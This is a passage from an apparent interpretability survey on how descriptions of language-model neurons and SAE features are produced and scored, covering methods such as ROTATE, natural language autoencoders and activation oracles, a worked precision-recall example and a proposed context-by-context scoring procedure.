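| Features of a TopK-type SAE | 80.7 | 27.8 | 7.0 |

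The first and third tests use a written description. In the second, a judge sees five passages and has to pick out the one that does not activate the unit, so guessing scores 20. The subunits were easier to describe than the neurons, but the judge was hardly better at picking out the passage that did not activate them. When the first test counted only activations above a quarter of the maximum, the subunits' score rose to 85.5, higher than for any other method. Their weak activations therefore seem to be harder to describe than their strong ones.

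Splitting a neuron in any way yields smaller units, which might be easier to describe just because they are smaller. Bağcı and colleagues checked this on an image model by dividing the weights at random. The images that activated the resulting units most strongly scored 35.7 for coherence, about the same as the 36.2 for whole neurons and well below the 64.9 for DUNE. Splitting does make a neuron's description longer. One Gemma neuron, first described as "text describing software development and troubleshooting", became 24 subunits, including one for the Middle East, one for scripting and one for consecutive items.

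A neuron can also be activated in different ways without having different meanings. For example, DUNE could split GPT-2 Large's neuron for "number" by which attention heads activate it. The split would help explain the mechanism but would be unnecessary in a catalogue.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, find the parts without using any text. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector $u$ by the unembedding matrix $W$ gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have scores near zero, the scores have high *kurtosis*, which Avrahamy and colleagues take as a sign of a single concept. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a vector $v$ that has high kurtosis and still resembles $u$, by minimising

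$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(Wv)\big) + 1 - \cos(u, v)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. Each result is a *channel*. No corpus influences which channels it finds, so the search itself avoids the BERT illusion, although the descriptions of the channels also draw on passages from the Pile.

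In a test of how much of a neuron's behaviour its channels cover, a judge read a passage that strongly activated the neuron and chose among five channel descriptions. The correct one described whichever of the neuron's channels best matched the passage, and the other four came from other neurons. The judge was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 49% for SAE features used the same way and 20% for guessing.

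Avrahamy and colleagues also merged the channel descriptions into a description of the whole neuron. These merged descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against those from a highly optimised pipeline based on top passages, when tested on passages ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. On the strongest passages, they nearly tied with a simpler baseline that combined top passages and promoted tokens. But every passage in the test activated the neuron, so the judge never saw a case where a description wrongly predicted activation. Under such a test, "weekdays or closing brackets" can hardly lose to "weekdays", even if half of its predictions are false.

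### Adding what the unit promotes

A fuller description can also cover the unit's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two methods of finding them that take little compute. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second amplifies the feature in 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. A language model then turns either list into a description.

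They scored each side separately. On the input side, a description passed if sentences written to fit it activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. On the output side, a judge compared the description with three sets of generated text and had to pick the set that the model wrote with this feature amplified, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream features of Gemma-2 2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with descriptions from top passages and 56.5% with descriptions from the unembedding matrix. Descriptions from top passages did better on the input side. Descriptions that combined the sources scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the best single source on both tests.

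They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features where both had passed the tests. In 41 cases the descriptions were similar, in 23 they complemented each other, and in another 23 the output description was more general. In the remaining 13 the descriptions had no clear relation.

Both output methods produce a context-free description. The first covers only the direct effect, and the second includes the later layers but averages over texts. If amplifying K raised "noon" by 2 in letters and "7" by 2 in timetables, the average over an even mix of the two would show both tokens rising by 1. The description would be "times and digits", which is wrong about each kind of text. Listing the raised tokens separately for letters and timetables would show that the effect depends on the kind of text.

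Output descriptions did help to find missing contexts. Researchers call a feature dead if it never fires on the texts that a catalogue uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for dead features based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the residual stream and 9% of those from the feed-forward block. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. A feature's failure to fire on one corpus is therefore weak evidence that it has no meaning.

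Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe an SAE feature using only its decoder direction and no context. In the best setting, with a 27-billion-parameter model, 56% of the descriptions agreed with well-supported descriptions in Neuronpedia. In the deepest layer tested of a 1-billion-parameter model, under 7% did. Neuronpedia's descriptions are based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If they leave out a condition, a description that leaves out the same condition can still count as agreeing.

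### Describing one activation at a time

Someone who only wants to know what a model represents at one point in a text doesn't need a description that holds in every context. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. For example, a user could give the trained model the activation vector at the word "Tuesday" in a contract and ask whether the passage sets a deadline.

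A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. A *verbalizer* turns an activation vector $h$ into text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into a vector $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to the activations of single tokens in layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, with the negative squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ as the reward. One of its tests is whether the descriptions reveal the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

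Such a description can mention the weekday, the contract and the deadline together, but context affects it only through the vector. If a letter and a timetable produced the same vector at "Tuesday", the verbalizer would treat the two alike, even if the model's later layers treated them differently. These methods also don't show what K contributes, and they need a new description for every token, so they cannot replace a catalogue of units.

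The reward for reconstruction does not guarantee that the text is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the objective doesn't require readable English. Supervised training at the start and a penalty for drifting from that early style keep the text fluent. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the objective also rewards claims equally if they lead to the same reconstruction. If the verbalizer falsely adds "written by a lawyer" and the reconstructor ignores those words, the reward does not change.

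A text can also identify an activation without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that during training, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but contained more unsupported details. Part of the problem is that the reward is based on a single reconstructed vector. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both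 descriptions earn the same reward. Chen's alternative rewards a description for the whole range of activations that fit it. Across three model families, it kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported details.

Oracles have a related problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. Its answer could then be right even if the original model never drew that conclusion.

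### A worked example

To see what an average score hides, take a unit that fires on A-tokens in news and on B-tokens in code, and is silent on everything else:

| | News | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A-tokens | fires on all 900 | silent on all 300 |
| B-tokens | silent on all 100 | fires on all 100 |

The description "A" is right about 900 of the 1,200 tokens it covers, a precision of 0.75. It covers 900 of the 1,000 tokens on which the unit fires, a recall of 0.90. The scores for three descriptions are:

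| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in news | F1 in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "A or B" | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| "A in news, B in code" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The description "A" has a recall of 1 in news but 0 in code, where all its predictions of firing are also false. Its overall F1 is still 0.82, which would look good in most catalogues. "A or B" seems slightly better overall, but it also makes 400 errors.

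The overall score also depends on the mix of texts. With nine times as much code, F1 would fall to 0.33 for "A" and to 0.56 for "A or B". The scores within news and within code would stay the same, because the unit and the descriptions would not have changed.

The two longer descriptions get nearly the same balanced accuracy. If the test also contains a million other tokens, on which the unit is inactive, "A or B" scores 0.9998 and the correct description scores 1. The describer may also miss B, since 35% of random samples of ten activations would include no B-token.

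### A scoring procedure

The example and the evidence on existing scores suggest eight steps. Researchers have tried several of them separately, but none of the studies described so far combines them all.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Fix the contexts before looking at the unit's activations | Partly tested: van der Ben and colleagues fixed four corpora, but wrote a new description for each |
| Report every context, and the worst one, beside the average | Inference from the worked example |
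| Keep whole contexts away from the describer | Partly tested: Avrahamy and colleagues judged descriptions on a second web corpus |
| Include near misses | Partly tested: Huang and colleagues and *SAGE* used newly written text, but did not vary the kind of document systematically |
| Repeat the draws within each context | Tested for draws and for corpora separately; comparing the two for one fixed description is an inference |
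| Score shuffled descriptions as well | Tested in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* |
| Score the input side and the output side separately | Tested by Gur-Arieh and colleagues; doing so in each context is an inference |
| Charge for length | Inference |

The first step stops a describer from choosing contexts to suit the result. The description "this unit means A in contexts where it fires on A" is true of any unit, so the contexts should be defined using information independent of the unit, such as a document's source, its language or its position in a conversation.

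A conditional description such as "A in news, B in code" can't be tested on a whole held-out context, such as recipes, because it doesn't cover that context. To be testable there, it needs a default, as in "B in code, A everywhere else". If the unit then fires on neither A nor B in recipes, the description is wrong, and testing on more news and code would not have shown this.

A near miss is a text where a plausible but wrong description predicts that the unit will fire, but it doesn't. For the conditional K, a weekday name in code is a near miss. Wherever possible, the test should use the same words inside and outside code. Programmers might write weekday names in lower case, and the unit could be responding to that instead of to the context. Near misses should be scored separately, because adding many of them to an ordinary sample changes the precision for reasons unrelated to the unit.

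Repeated draws show how large a difference between contexts has to be before it means anything. Suppose a description's score varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the test uses five draws in each of two contexts. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$0.2 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.13$$

A gap of 0.1 could then easily be noise, while a gap of 0.5 is almost four standard errors. The description, the judge and the passage length must stay the same throughout, because a change in any of them could also cause a gap.

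Shuffled descriptions, which are taken from other units, show how well a description can score without matching the unit. For a unit that fires only in code, they should come from other units that also fire in code, because even the description "code" would look precise next to a random one such as "romantic poetry". A description with five parts should be compared with shuffled descriptions that also have five parts, because of the best-of-five effect in PRISM. The comparison should also include rules that ignore the description, such as counting the marked tokens.

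To test descriptions of a unit's effect on output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used three open-ended prompts, which is too few to represent different contexts. A fuller test would amplify or remove the unit in each fixed context and check for the predicted effect. The description of a unit's effects may need a condition that the description of its triggers does not, since the effects can vary while the triggers stay the same.

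Length could be penalized by counting the errors that each added word removes, measured on texts the describer has not seen. Compared with "A", the description "A or B" adds two words and removes no errors, while "A in news, B in code" adds five words and removes 400 errors, or 80 per word. Some penalty for length seems necessary because longer descriptions can score higher on a test without being more accurate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a longer description helps on their input test because the sentences written from it are more likely to contain at least one token that activates the feature.

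### Where to stop dividing

One objection is that contexts can be divided without any natural limit. News includes sports news, which includes football reports, and each division leaves fewer examples. Suppose a description is right 90% of the time everywhere, and a test divides the text into 50 contexts with ten triggers each. There is a 97% probability that at least one context will score 70% or lower by chance alone. The worst score is therefore informative only if the contexts are few and large, or if a second sample confirms it. How finely to divide the text is partly a choice, so two careful researchers could reach different verdicts on the same unit.

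Rare contexts may also matter to some readers and not to others. If K behaves oddly only in medieval charters, few users of a catalogue will meet the exception, and a score weighted by how common each context is would rightly count it for little. But someone who monitors a model for deception should weight contexts by how much harm an error there would do, since the behaviour they fear may be rare and occur in unusual settings. A single score cannot suit both readers, which is a practical reason to publish the score for each context.

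Finally, a short description with known faults may be more useful to a reader than a complete one. Someone browsing 30,000 features for one to investigate won't read 24 lines about each, and "days of the week" is a good starting point even if it fails in code. But someone who later builds a monitor on that feature needs to know about the exception. A catalogue could help both readers by keeping the short phrase and adding the context where it is least accurate, as in "days of the week; fails in code".
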